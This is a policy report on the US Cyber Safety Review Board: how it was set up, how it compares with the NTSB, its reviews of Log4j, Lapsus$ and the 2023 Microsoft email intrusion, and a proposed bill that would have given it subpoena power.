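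The damage so far seems modest. Daniel told Roll Call that information sharing had not changed much under the short extensions, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting. He also wants Congress to update the law for AI, for example by covering distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Lawmakers have little time for that while they are fighting over whether to renew the law. A bipartisan House bill on frontier AI would also renew the law, Cybersecurity Dive reported, which ties its future to the dispute over whether federal AI rules should override state ones.

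### The catalog of software flaws

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, or CVE, gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that a software maker, a security company and a hospital's IT department can tell they are discussing the same flaw. The catalog added about 40,000 entries in 2024. CISA depends on it heavily. When the agency orders civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that hackers are already exploiting, it identifies the flaws by their CVE numbers.

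MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program since 1999, and CISA pays for it through a contract. That contract was the program's main protection, but it would lapse on a set date unless an official renewed it, as would the Cyber Safety Review Board.

On April 15, 2025, a letter from MITRE to the board of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program leaked. It warned that MITRE's contract to run the program would expire the next day and that a break in service could disrupt vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response. Security professionals were alarmed, and CISA extended the contract by eleven months within about a day. The program had come within hours of losing its funding because a renewal had not gone through, though nobody in government had announced a decision to end it.

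Some members of the program's board responded by announcing a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, so that the catalog would no longer depend on a single government sponsor. CISA argued in September 2025 that the program should stay in public hands and that the agency should lead it. Private funding would protect the catalog from federal budget fights, but its funders might also sell products whose flaws it lists.

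In 2026 members of Congress took up another answer, an amendment that would codify the program. CISA can now decline to renew the program's contract. Codification would make the program a duty that only Congress could remove, but it would not provide money or staff. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that adds details such as severity to the catalog's entries, now does so for only some of them, which Daniel also attributes to lower staffing and funding. Open-source developers have received a large number of bug reports from AI tools, so the catalog's workload is likely to grow whether or not Congress codifies the program.

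## How the Cyber Safety Review Board was set up

The SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers went undetected for most of 2020, led to the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The hackers stole information from agencies including the Treasury and the National Nuclear Security Administration, according to ProPublica. They also got into the email of the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, according to SecurityWeek's *This is not the first time lawmakers have been unhappy*.

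After a hack, the victim, the police and the regulators may all investigate for their own purposes. Tim Erlin, an executive at the software company Tripwire, pointed out in FCW's *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* (2021) that victims usually pay private firms to investigate and do not have to disclose the findings. The White House wanted an incident review body, which investigates why something failed and publishes recommendations without assigning legal liability. It argued in *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) that organizations too often repeat the mistakes of the past.

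### Why the White House used an order

Setting up the Board by executive order was faster than passing a bill like the one that created CISA. Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on May 12, 2021, five months after investigators discovered the SolarWinds intrusion. The White House did not need new authority, because section 871 of the Homeland Security Act already allowed panels of this kind. But only Congress could give the Board subpoena power or its own appropriation.

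DHS then lost some of the time that the order had saved. The order gave the Board 90 days to finish its first review but set no deadline for creating the Board. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas chartered it on September 21, 2021, but it had no members until February 2022. In January 2022, Senator Mark Warner, chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained that the government could not get ahead of cyber threats if it needed nearly a year to organize a review group. SecurityWeek reported that DHS promised an announcement soon but did not explain the delay. The Board would again have no members after January 2025.

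Supporters called the idea a "cyber NTSB", after the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transportation accidents. Some experts doubted that the model would work for cyber incidents. Jim Langevin, who had backed the creation of CISA, told FCW that a review board didn't suit the task because there were too many cyber incidents and the field changed too fast. He preferred a Bureau of Cyber Statistics that would study incidents in aggregate.

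Langevin's bureau would produce statistics, which can show how often a type of failure happens, while a review board would explain how a particular failure came about. Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman, told the Associated Press that the crashes the agency really pursues are mostly ones that surprise even the experts. A board like that does not need to review every incident, but it does need to choose carefully which ones to review.

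Tatyana Bolton of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the timelines alone made a cyber NTSB "almost impossible". Bolton also wanted the administration to wait for the Senate to confirm the first national cyber director, and to sort out who was responsible for what during an incident, before creating new panels. Bolton was partly right about the timelines, since the Board finished its first review but took nearly 136 days instead of 90.

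### Section 5 and the charter

Section 5 of the order required the Secretary to establish the Board under section 871, in consultation with the Attorney General. The Board would review "significant cyber incidents" affecting civilian federal systems or non-federal systems. The 2016 directive defines that term by the harm, not by who caused it, as Hanson notes, so an accidental outage could qualify.

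The Board did not choose its own cases. The order let the president or the Secretary assign a review at any time. It also required the Secretary to convene the Board whenever the government formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, a temporary team of agencies that manages the response to a serious incident. DHS's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) shows that the charter also let the director of CISA assign reviews. The order itself assigned the first review, of SolarWinds, but the Board never carried it out.

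In January 2024, a technology trade group complained to the Senate that it was unclear how officials chose incidents for the Board to review. The following month, CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a Q&A page, listed the factors they considered. These included how severe the incident was, whether it exposed weaknesses that other organizations might share, whether others had already analyzed it at length, and anything else that would make a review in the public interest. The last factor left officials almost complete discretion. The Board had already advised against fixed thresholds in 2022, asking only that no agency interfere with how it conducted a review once assigned.

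The order required members from the Defense Department, the Justice Department, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, along with people from private cybersecurity or software companies. The charter allowed up to 20 members, and the Board had 15, seven of them from outside government. The Secretary delegated appointments to the director of CISA, who had to coordinate with the DHS under secretary for policy. Every two years the Secretary would name a chair and a deputy chair, one from government and one from the private sector. The charter gave the first term as chair to the under secretary, Robert Silvers. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, became deputy chair.

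When the Board finished a review, it gave its recommendations to the Secretary, who passed them to the president through the national security adviser. Under the charter, the Board's advice would become public "whenever possible", with redactions for sensitive material, though section 5 did not require publication. The charter also limited the Board to an advisory role. The Board could not order anyone to adopt its recommendations, and agencies did not have to reply to them.

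Under the order, unless the president directed otherwise, the Secretary "shall extend" the Board every two years "as the Secretary of Homeland Security deems appropriate", which left the Secretary some discretion. In the public notice, DHS wrote only that the Secretary "may" extend it. DHS approved a renewed charter in September 2023, which under section 871 could last until September 2025 at the latest.

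### Voluntary cooperation and borrowed staff

The Board could not compel anyone to answer its questions. In a self-assessment, the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) reported that more than 80 companies responded during its first review, but some organizations refused all or part of its requests. The Board considered this review an easy case because the software flaw affected thousands of organizations, few of which faced an investigation over it. It expected more trouble reviewing a single company that had reasons to keep quiet.

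The Cyber Safety Review Board's third review examined a 2023 intrusion at Microsoft. Microsoft cooperated fully, according to the Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). This is weak evidence that the Board could do serious work without subpoenas. Microsoft does a great deal of business with the federal government, so refusing would have been awkward. A company with fewer government contracts might have refused.

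All the members had other jobs, most of them demanding. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, Tarah Wheeler (2024), a security specialist who had studied the NTSB as a model, described a "low-output and very collaborative volunteer board" whose members could not easily find time for deep analysis. She blamed the Board's design and praised its members.

Part-time seats had advantages, however. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, from DFRLab, a research group at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, points out that they attracted senior people who would not have resigned from their jobs to serve. Having the NSA's head of cybersecurity as a federal member also helped the Board get classified intelligence.

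The Board had no budget line, and CISA supplied its staff. The charter called for five full-time employees, but in October 2022, after the first review, the Board was still urging CISA to assign them promptly and reported that members had filled the gaps in their own time. It asked for steady appropriations and a permanent staff, and told DHS that the best way to secure the money was for Congress to establish the Board in law.

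### Conflicts of interest and recusal

Private-sector members served as special government employees, a legal category for people who work for the government part-time and must follow federal ethics rules. They acted as individuals and could not share what they learned with their employers. But some of those employers, including Google, Verizon and the security company Palo Alto Networks, competed with companies that the Board might have to review.

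Silvers described the safeguards against conflicts of interest in a Lawfare podcast, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024). Every member had to disclose all their assets and sources of income to DHS. At the start of each review, career ethics lawyers at the department checked every member for potential conflicts. A member could have to step aside, for that review only, if it involved their employer's products, a competitor's products or their own investments.

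DHS announced the Microsoft review in August 2023, and Adkins recused herself the same day because Google competes with Microsoft. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and by then ran a think tank, replaced her as deputy chair. Axios' *Government board pins China hack on Microsoft's 'inadequate' cybersecurity strategies* (2024) reported that three of the 15 members, whom it did not identify, did not take part.

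Ethics lawyers removed people over conflicts of interest, but DHS did not publish the criteria the lawyers used, so outsiders had to trust their judgment. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, overstated the problem when he wrote to DHS in 2025 that there was "no accountability mechanism to prevent conflicts of interest".

Miller (2024), in *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, testified for the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade group that had complained about case selection. The council's members disagreed about whether industry should sit on the Board. Some thought the Board needed the knowledge that security companies get from watching attacks across many customers. Others feared that commercial rivalry would influence the Board's findings, or appear to, and suggested that only federal employees staff the reviews.

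Federal employees also have conflicts of interest, which the recusal rules did less to address. For the Microsoft review, the Board interviewed the NSA, the FBI and CISA, and an official from each also took part as a member on the agency's behalf. DFRLab notes that officials may hesitate to find fault with their own agency.

### Comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board

Wheeler asked senators to imagine an NTSB built like the Board. In that version, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air travel, would investigate crashes alongside Boeing's chief pilot and a senior Delta executive. Based on the NTSB's and DFRLab's descriptions, the actual NTSB differs from the Board in nearly every part of its design.

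| | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order and a charter that DHS had to renew every two years | Acts of Congress |
| Independence | Part of DHS, with a DHS official as chair | Independent agency since 1975 |
| Members | 15, all part-time; the CISA director appointed them | Five, full-time; the president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms |
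| Compulsion | None | Subpoena power |
| Investigators | Five CISA employees, under the charter | About 400 employees in total |
| Response to recommendations | No duty to reply | The Transportation Department must reply within 90 days |

The NTSB also has an easier job in some respects. It hands a case to the FBI or local police if it determines that a crash was a crime, whereas hackers caused most of the incidents the Board was set up to study. Victims of a hack have more to keep confidential than an airline does after a crash. Aviation has a strong regulator that can turn a recommendation into a rule, and software has no comparable regulator. For these reasons, subpoena power and a larger staff would not have given the Board the NTSB's influence.

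The NTSB took about half a century to reach its present form. In 1926 Congress gave the Commerce Department the job of investigating air accidents. The department's aviation bureau also had to promote flying, and Congress came to think the bureau worked too closely with airlines and manufacturers to be objective, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. A 1935 crash that killed Senator Bronson Cutting of New Mexico added to the pressure for change. In 1938 Congress created a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents without industry or government influence.

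That board lasted two years, even though it was established by statute. In 1940 Franklin Roosevelt used a power granted by Congress to reorganize the aviation agencies, and he moved accident investigation to a bureau of the new Civil Aeronautics Board. It stayed there until Congress created the NTSB in a 1966 act, according to the NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. The NTSB opened in April 1967 with 185 employees from the old bureau, according to State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

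The NTSB at first belonged to the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA, so it often had to investigate a sister agency. A 1974 law made the NTSB fully independent the following April. The Cyber Safety Review Board had the same difficulty with CISA, which supplied the Board's staff and also helps protect the federal networks whose breaches the Board reviewed.

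## The Board's three reviews

DHS published the Cyber Safety Review Board's three reviews in July 2022, August 2023 and April 2024. The first covered the Log4j flaw in free software, the second a group of young hackers, and the third a break-in at Microsoft. Under the 2021 order, the Board was supposed to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, but Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA director Jen Easterly assigned it Log4j instead.

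### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is free software that records what happens inside other programs, and developers have built it into thousands of packages. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba told the nonprofit behind Log4j that a feature dating from 2013 could give an attacker broad control of a machine. Someone made the flaw public before a fix was available, and defenders had to find and update every copy before attackers exploited it.

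The Board had to establish what happened in the Log4j event and what others should learn from it. It heard from nearly 80 organizations and individuals, including software developers, users and security professionals, according to its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The Board studied how people had written, adopted and patched the software, because it had no equivalent of the wreckage that air crash investigators examine. It conceded that it had not reached some sectors in the time available, including makers of medical devices and home networking equipment.

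The Board's main finding on Log4j was that most organizations did not know where they were using it. No customer list existed, and many companies had it only because a supplier had built it into another product. The organizations that responded best kept good inventories of their software, but few could respond as quickly as necessary. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. The Board called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" and expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

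The Board also found that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts predicted, and it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure. It admitted that the evidence for this was poor. Nobody kept authoritative figures, and many organizations did not record attacks that used Log4j. Subpoena power would not have helped, because the missing records had never been created. Jim Langevin's proposed Bureau of Cyber Statistics might have filled that gap.

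The Board also asked the Chinese government whether it had punished Alibaba, as press reports suggested, for reporting the Log4j flaw to the software's maintainers. The government sent a statement about Log4j that did not answer the question. The Board worried that China's disclosure laws might let the government learn of serious flaws before anyone had fixed them.

Many of the 19 recommendations repeated good practice, such as keeping an accurate software inventory and having a plan for handling vulnerabilities. Four of the last five were to explore, examine or study an idea, such as a baseline software transparency requirement for federal vendors.

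It is hard to tell whether anyone acted on this advice. A company that improved its inventory in 2022 may have done so because of the Board or because Log4j had disrupted its work the previous December. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024) is the best official check, but it does not settle the matter. The GAO was auditing whether agencies had carried out the 2021 order, which on this point required only that the Board's advice reach the president.

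### The Lapsus$ hackers

Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, based mainly in Britain and Brazil, with eight to ten known members in April 2022, some of them teenagers. In 2021 and 2022 the group attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies, stole source code, demanded money, and discussed the attacks on a public Telegram channel.

Easterly asked the Board to review these attacks. It was unclear how such a group had breached companies with large security budgets. Researchers could not reliably distinguish Lapsus$ from several related groups, so the Board studied their shared methods rather than trying to determine who had carried out each attack.

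The Cyber Safety Review Board heard from nearly 40 organizations and individuals, including security firms, law enforcement agencies, independent researchers and several of the victims, according to its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). It also used about 130 public sources, because so much of the hackers' activity was public.

The Board found a widespread weakness in the one-time codes that many companies text to employees as a second check after the password. The hackers tricked or bribed phone company staff into moving an employee's number to the hackers' own SIM card, which then received the codes. The Board heard of store employees who did this for as little as $500 to $1,000. Companies that used hardware-backed login methods, which do not depend on a phone number, resisted these attacks best.

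The hackers also attacked companies through their contractors. Many businesses give outside firms access to sensitive systems for customer support and similar work, and some had never considered this access in their security planning. Some of the hackers posed as police officers and sent communications companies fake emergency requests for customers' personal data.

The Board recommended that companies move away from text-message codes, that phone companies let customers lock their accounts against SIM swaps, and that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and Federal Trade Commission penalize carriers with lax controls. It also asked Congress to consider funding programs that steer young people away from hacking. Britain and the Netherlands had such programs, but the Board found none in the United States.

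The best evidence that anyone acted on the Board's reviews comes from the FCC. Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, told ProPublica that the first two reviews had led to important government changes, such as new FCC rules related to cellphones. But the FCC announced its proposal on SIM swaps on July 11, 2023, about two weeks before the date on the Board's report, which describes the proposal as awaiting a final vote. The Board may have strengthened the case for the rules, but it probably wasn't the reason for them.

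Some organizations that Lapsus$ had attacked refused to take part in the review. Silvers and his deputy, Heather Adkins, wrote that this had restricted what the Board could learn, and asked Congress for a limited subpoena power as a "backstop". The Board still thought it had enough information for strong recommendations, and it probably did, because the weakness of text-message login codes was already well known. But companies that had handled an attack badly had the most reason to refuse, so the Board may have learned more about successful defenses than about the worst failures.

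### What Microsoft's stolen key allowed

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese state read email belonging to 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, U.S. Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon of Nebraska. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, shortly before Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited Beijing.

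The accounts were on Microsoft Exchange Online, a cloud email service. When someone signs in to such a service, it issues a token, a piece of data that works as a temporary pass. The service signs each token with a secret cryptographic key, and its mail servers accept a token with a valid signature without requiring the password again. Anyone who steals the key can therefore create tokens in other people's names without their passwords.

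The stolen key, which Microsoft had created in 2016, should have been useless to the hackers. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, and it was a key for personal accounts, such as Hotmail, so it should not have opened the accounts of companies or governments.

But Microsoft never retired the key, and a flaw let it open business accounts as well. Customers had asked for a single place to look up Microsoft's active keys, so Microsoft listed the personal and business keys together but did not properly update the software that was supposed to tell them apart. The key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world. The key could also have opened some other Microsoft cloud applications, though Microsoft was confident that the hackers had used it only for email.

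The State Department discovered the intrusion and told Microsoft on June 16. The department paid for a premium license that included detailed logs of who was opening mailboxes, and its security staff had used those logs to build an alert they called "Big Yellow Taxi". The Commerce Department did not have the license. Microsoft turned on the extra logging for Commerce after the intrusion but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them.

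### The cascade of errors

Mayorkas asked the Board in August 2023 to assess the intrusion and review more broadly how cloud companies check users' identities. The Board heard from 20 organizations. They included Microsoft, its competitors Google, Amazon and Oracle, the State and Commerce Departments, American intelligence and law enforcement agencies, the British and Canadian cybersecurity centers, and several security companies.

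The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened" and blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft. It meant that several safeguards had been missing or broken at once, and that fixing even one of them might have stopped the hackers or limited the damage:

- Microsoft replaced its personal-account keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 it stopped replacing them at all, after the process caused a major outage.
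- It had automated the same job for business keys but had not extended the automation to personal ones.
- It had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.
- It let keys for personal accounts open business accounts.
- It had no way to detect tokens that carried a valid signature but that its own systems had never issued.

Microsoft also lacked the logs it needed to work out how or when the hackers had stolen the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. It still had no answer when the Board finished its review, nine months after the discovery.

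### Why the Board called the security culture inadequate

Errors alone do not prove that a company has a bad culture, but the Board gave six other reasons for its verdict. A customer had to tell Microsoft that something was wrong. In 2021 Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop that the same hackers had already compromised. Other cloud companies had safeguards that Microsoft did not. Microsoft left a false public statement uncorrected for months. Russian state hackers broke into its corporate email in a separate incident that it disclosed in January 2024. Finally, the Board thought Microsoft should meet the highest standards because so many governments and businesses depend on it. That is a reason to judge the company strictly, but it is little evidence about its culture.

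The comparison with other companies is the most convincing of these. Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, and Google later linked the 2023 intrusion to the same group. After 2009 Google rebuilt its identity system so that, wherever possible, it records each token it issues and can recognize its own tokens. Amazon uses separate keys for each customer's users. The safeguards the Board recommended were each already in use at one or more major providers, so Microsoft could not easily have called them impractical. However, the Board learned about these practices from Google, Amazon and Oracle, which all compete with Microsoft. Adkins had stepped aside from the review, but Google was still one of its main witnesses.

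The Board's questions had their clearest effect on a false statement by Microsoft. On September 6, 2023, Microsoft wrote on its blog that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realized it had no crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. It considered the error "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause would also believe it had fixed the problem.

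The Board kept asking when Microsoft would correct the post. Microsoft replied at one point that explaining its thinking would disclose legally privileged information. On March 5, 2024, it said it would correct the post in the near future, and it published a correction a week later, as the Board was finishing its review. A subpoena would probably not have sped up the correction, since it does not normally override legal privilege and cannot make a company correct a blog post.

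The Board made 25 recommendations. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform with specific dates, and suggested that the company delay new cloud features until it had made substantial improvements. Microsoft had charged extra for security logs "until recently", and the Board asked all cloud companies to stop doing so. It also proposed a phone alert for victims of serious hacks, modeled on the alerts police use for missing children. Bacon had thought Microsoft's warning email might be a fraud.

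One recommendation was meant to make up for the lack of legal force. The Board wanted CISA to ask the government's major cloud providers each year which of the recommended safeguards they used, and to publish their answers and any refusals to answer.

### What Microsoft and Congress did next

Microsoft announced changes and said it would carry out all of the Board's recommendations, according to ProPublica. Microsoft had already launched a security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, three months after Mayorkas ordered the review. Rob Joyce, who had served on the Board as the NSA's director of cybersecurity, wrote a few days after publication that he had seen "significant effort" by the company to fix its older systems and improve basic security.

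This is better evidence of a response than either earlier review produced, but it consists of a company's promise and one well-informed member's impression. It is also unclear how much of the response was due to the Board, since Microsoft had its own reasons to act after Chinese hackers read a cabinet secretary's email.

The House Committee on Homeland Security questioned Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, at a hearing on the report in June 2024. Smith said the company was making security its top priority. The Board's report gave Congress a detailed public account of what went wrong, and members could question the company about it directly.

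Despite the recusals, Smith also criticized the Board for including executives from Microsoft's competitors and warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had.

### The missing SolarWinds review

Silvers told ProPublica that DHS never had the Board review SolarWinds because government and industry had already "closely studied" the attack, and that the Board should review incidents where there was more left to learn. He called Log4j a "perfect use case" for a first review and said the White House had agreed.

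The GAO did not accept this at first. In a draft of its 2024 audit, it found that the Board had not met the requirement and recommended that DHS direct the Board to carry out the review. DHS objected that the Log4j report's references to SolarWinds, along with CISA's earlier research, had met the intent of the order. It also called the order's 90-day deadline "unachievable" and said a new review would duplicate earlier work.

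The GAO changed its mind and rated the requirement fully implemented. It counted the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes, and a secret 2021 review by the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy and security staff. ProPublica reported that the GAO had not seen the secret review but had interviewed people who worked on it.

DHS had a reasonable argument for spending the Board's limited time elsewhere. The GAO's rating is much harder to defend, because it treated a decision not to do something as having done it. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a public report, unlike a secret one, would have given security professionals a detailed account of a major attack. Wheeler's *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* called the Log4j report clear and helpful but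 argued that the Board could learn more from incidents with a greater impact.

The omission looked worse after the Microsoft review. The Russian hackers in the SolarWinds attack had also used a flaw in a Microsoft product. ProPublica reported a whistleblower's claim that Microsoft had long known about the flaw and refused to address it. The whistleblower blamed a culture that put profit ahead of security. Government investigators had not identified or interviewed this person for any of their SolarWinds reports. Senator Ron Wyden said "real oversight" might have prevented the 2023 hack.

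DHS rejected this, saying that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have uncovered the problems behind the later one. DHS is probably right that such a review would not have found the 2016 key. Microsoft's leading theory is that the hackers got the key through their 2021 break-in, before the Board had any members. But a critical report in mid-2022 would have given Microsoft almost a year to improve its security before the hackers used the key, and retiring the key would have stopped them. The Board might not have been able to write such a report, because it had no power to demand Microsoft's internal records and the whistleblower might not have come forward.

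Wyden also suspected that DHS avoided a SolarWinds review because it would have documented serious negligence by the government, whose defenses had failed to detect the attack. He was guessing at the motive, but the guess is hard to dismiss because DHS both ran the Board and helped choose its subjects.

Only Biden could have insisted on the SolarWinds review, and according to Silvers, the White House agreed to begin with something else. A statute requiring the review might not have produced it either, since CISA missed the deadline Congress set for its incident reporting rule. But Congress could then have complained that DHS was breaking the law.

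### What the Board achieved without compulsion

The Board learned more without subpoenas than its critics might have expected. Dozens of organizations helped with each of the first two reviews. In the third, the Board obtained facts that Microsoft had not made public, including that the company had stopped replacing its keys after an outage.

Subpoena power would have helped most with Lapsus$, where known victims refused to talk, and perhaps with SolarWinds, where the important evidence was inside Microsoft. It would not have helped with China's silence or the missing data on Log4j attacks.

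It also would not have made anyone follow the Board's advice. Even CISA, which supplied the Board's staff, was slow to follow it. After the Log4j review, the Board recommended changes to its own operations, such as better procedures for requesting information and handling classified material. CISA officials told the GAO that they were making progress but provided no evidence of it. In April 2024, the GAO recommended that the Board document what it had done or planned to do about these changes. DHS agreed, but the GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

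The Board's success with Microsoft may also have made voluntary cooperation harder to get. In 2022 it had reassured companies that it was "not focused on assigning blame". It mostly kept to that in the Lapsus$ review, naming victims only if they agreed or their involvement was already public. Then Microsoft cooperated fully, and the Board published a report that blamed the company by name and criticized its culture. Its directness made the report more useful, but also gave other companies a reason not to volunteer for later reviews. The Board never found out how much this would matter, because DHS dismissed its members before they could finish their review of the Salt Typhoon intrusions into telecommunications companies.

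## The attempt to write the Board into law

The members of the Cyber Safety Review Board drafted the bill that would have made it permanent. The 2021 order had asked them for advice on the Board's future powers and structure. On April 24, 2023, they voted to send Congress a legislative proposal, according to The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*. Two days later, Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, confirmed at a security conference in San Francisco that DHS was working on the bill with Congress and the White House.

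CISA published the bill's text and an official analysis as *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. Most of the section on the Board's structure came from the order and the charter, and the main addition was subpoena power.

### What the draft would have changed

The draft would have added a section to the Homeland Security Act directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to establish the Board within DHS. The section had no expiry date, so the Board would no longer have needed renewal every two years.

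The Secretary would be able to appoint up to 20 members, and the numbers of federal and non-federal members could not differ by more than one. Seven agencies would have a guaranteed seat: the five that the order named, DHS, and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House. Non-federal members would serve unpaid for renewable two-year terms and need a security clearance. They could not take part in any matter in which their employer had a financial interest, a rule that would have put the Board's recusal practice into statute.

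The draft would still have let the president or the Secretary order a review, and it would also have let the Board start one itself by a two-thirds vote. On a full Board of 20, that means 14 votes, so even if all ten outside members wanted to examine a government failure, they would have needed four federal officials to join them. The draft also left out the order's one automatic trigger for a review, the formation of a Cyber Unified Coordination Group.

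The draft would have required DHS to assign permanent staff to the Board, but it set no number and authorized no money, so a Secretary could have complied by assigning two people. Silvers also asked Congress to fund the Board, Federal News Network reported.

The Secretary would have had to share each report, "or portions thereof", with interested parties and the public. This was firmer than the charter's "whenever possible", although the Secretary could still have chosen which portions to share. No one could have used a report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. A Microsoft customer, for example, could have read the Board's 2024 review but would have needed other evidence to win a case over the intrusion. The rule would have made it safer for companies to be frank, but somewhat harder for the people they had harmed to win damages.

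### How the subpoenas would have worked

The chair would first have had to ask for the information. If the chair found the answer deficient, the federal members would vote on a subpoena, which would need two-thirds of those voting, or five votes if seven voted. Under the draft, they were to consider, among other things, whether more time or another source would produce the material, how much the review needed it, and whether a subpoena would disrupt a law enforcement or diplomatic effort. Non-federal members could recommend a subpoena but not join the deliberations or the vote.

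If a company ignored the subpoena, the chair could ask the Attorney General to sue in federal court, and a judge could punish continued refusal as contempt. The Board could not sue on its own, so the Justice Department could have left a subpoena unenforced by declining to sue.

Companies that cooperated voluntarily would have received legal protections, which DHS adapted from the 2022 incident reporting law:

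- The public could not obtain the material through freedom of information requests.
- Nobody could sue a company for handing over documents, or use the submission itself as evidence in court.
- Regulators could not take enforcement action based solely on what a company had volunteered, though they could use it in writing new rules.
- A company would not lose legal privilege or trade secret protection by sharing the material.

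A company that answered the chair's request would still have counted as a volunteer and kept these guarantees, which it would have lost by waiting for a subpoena. Trey Herr, who led the Atlantic Council's cyber program, told the Senate in written testimony that this was a clever incentive. The clause on privilege might have helped in the review of Microsoft, which had cited legal privilege.

The proposed subpoena power would not have covered federal, state or local government bodies, or their employees acting in an official role. In a review of SolarWinds, the Board could have compelled Microsoft to produce records but not the agencies whose defenses had failed. Herr wanted the power to cover uncooperative branches of government as well as companies.

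### Whether it would have protected the members

DHS dismissed all the Board's members in January 2025, and the draft would not have prevented this. It let the Secretary appoint the members and put no limit on removing them. Non-federal members would have had two-year terms, but courts have generally not treated a fixed term alone as protection against dismissal. The draft also set no deadline for filling vacancies.

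The draft would have made an empty Board illegal. It set a maximum size and no explicit minimum, but the seven guaranteed federal seats and the balance rule together implied at least 13 members. A Secretary who left those seats empty would have been breaking a statute, so Congress would have had stronger grounds to object than if the Secretary had neglected an executive order. The Secretary also could not have abolished the Board under section 872. It is hard to see, however, who could have sued over an empty Board.

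A Secretary could also have legally dismissed every member and appointed 13 more agreeable people. The draft required the Board to finish any review it began but set no deadline, and the new members could have written a very different report on Salt Typhoon from the one their predecessors intended.

### The hearing of January 17, 2024

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held an hour-long hearing on the Board nine months after DHS released the draft, while the Microsoft review was under way. The witnesses were Herr, Tarah Wheeler, and John Miller of the Information Technology Industry Council. None of them supported the draft unchanged.

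| | Where the Board should sit | Who should serve | Subpoena power |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS draft | Inside DHS | Up to 20, split between federal officials and unpaid outsiders | Yes, by a vote of federal members |
| Wheeler | In an independent agency | Full-time members | Yes, but only for an independent Board |
| Herr | In DHS for now, independent later | Half full-time, half part-time | Yes, largely as in the draft |
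| Miller | CISA is a "viable home" | Member companies disagreed | Premature |

Wheeler and Herr both argued that the Board needed the power to compel evidence. Wheeler told senators that a lawyer once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to contain an incident, and that the real answers are often about three layers below what companies tell the Board. But she opposed giving subpoena power to the Board as it then existed. Companies might see a subpoena from the Board's industry members as an attack on a competitor, and one from its government officials as indirect regulation.

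The draft dealt with the first problem by keeping industry members out of the vote. Miller replied that companies would still see a Board with half its members from the private sector issuing subpoenas to those members' competitors. The Washington Times (2024) gave this some support, reporting on the day of the hearing that Congress might give "certain tech executives special investigatory powers", although the draft denied them a vote. The draft was weaker on Wheeler's second problem, because its limits on regulators covered only volunteered material.

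Miller also argued that Congress should wait to see what the 2022 incident reporting law produced, since CISA was still writing the rules for it and the law already gave the agency a subpoena power. Herr answered that incident reports were like the labels on a folder's tabs, and a Board review was like the contents. The argument for waiting has since weakened, because the reporting rule was still not final in September 2026.

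Miller's better argument was that Congress should try incentives before compulsion. Some Lapsus$ victims had refused to talk to the Board, but the Board had no statutory protection to offer them, so nobody knew how many would have talked if protected. However, Miller's council wanted the protections to cover everything the Board acquired, "both voluntarily provided or otherwise", which would have given companies little reason to volunteer information before they were subpoenaed.

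Silvers said in 2023 that subpoenas would be rare, arguing that the NTSB "almost never uses" its own because it gets cooperation without them. That is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much companies cooperate because they know the NTSB could compel them.

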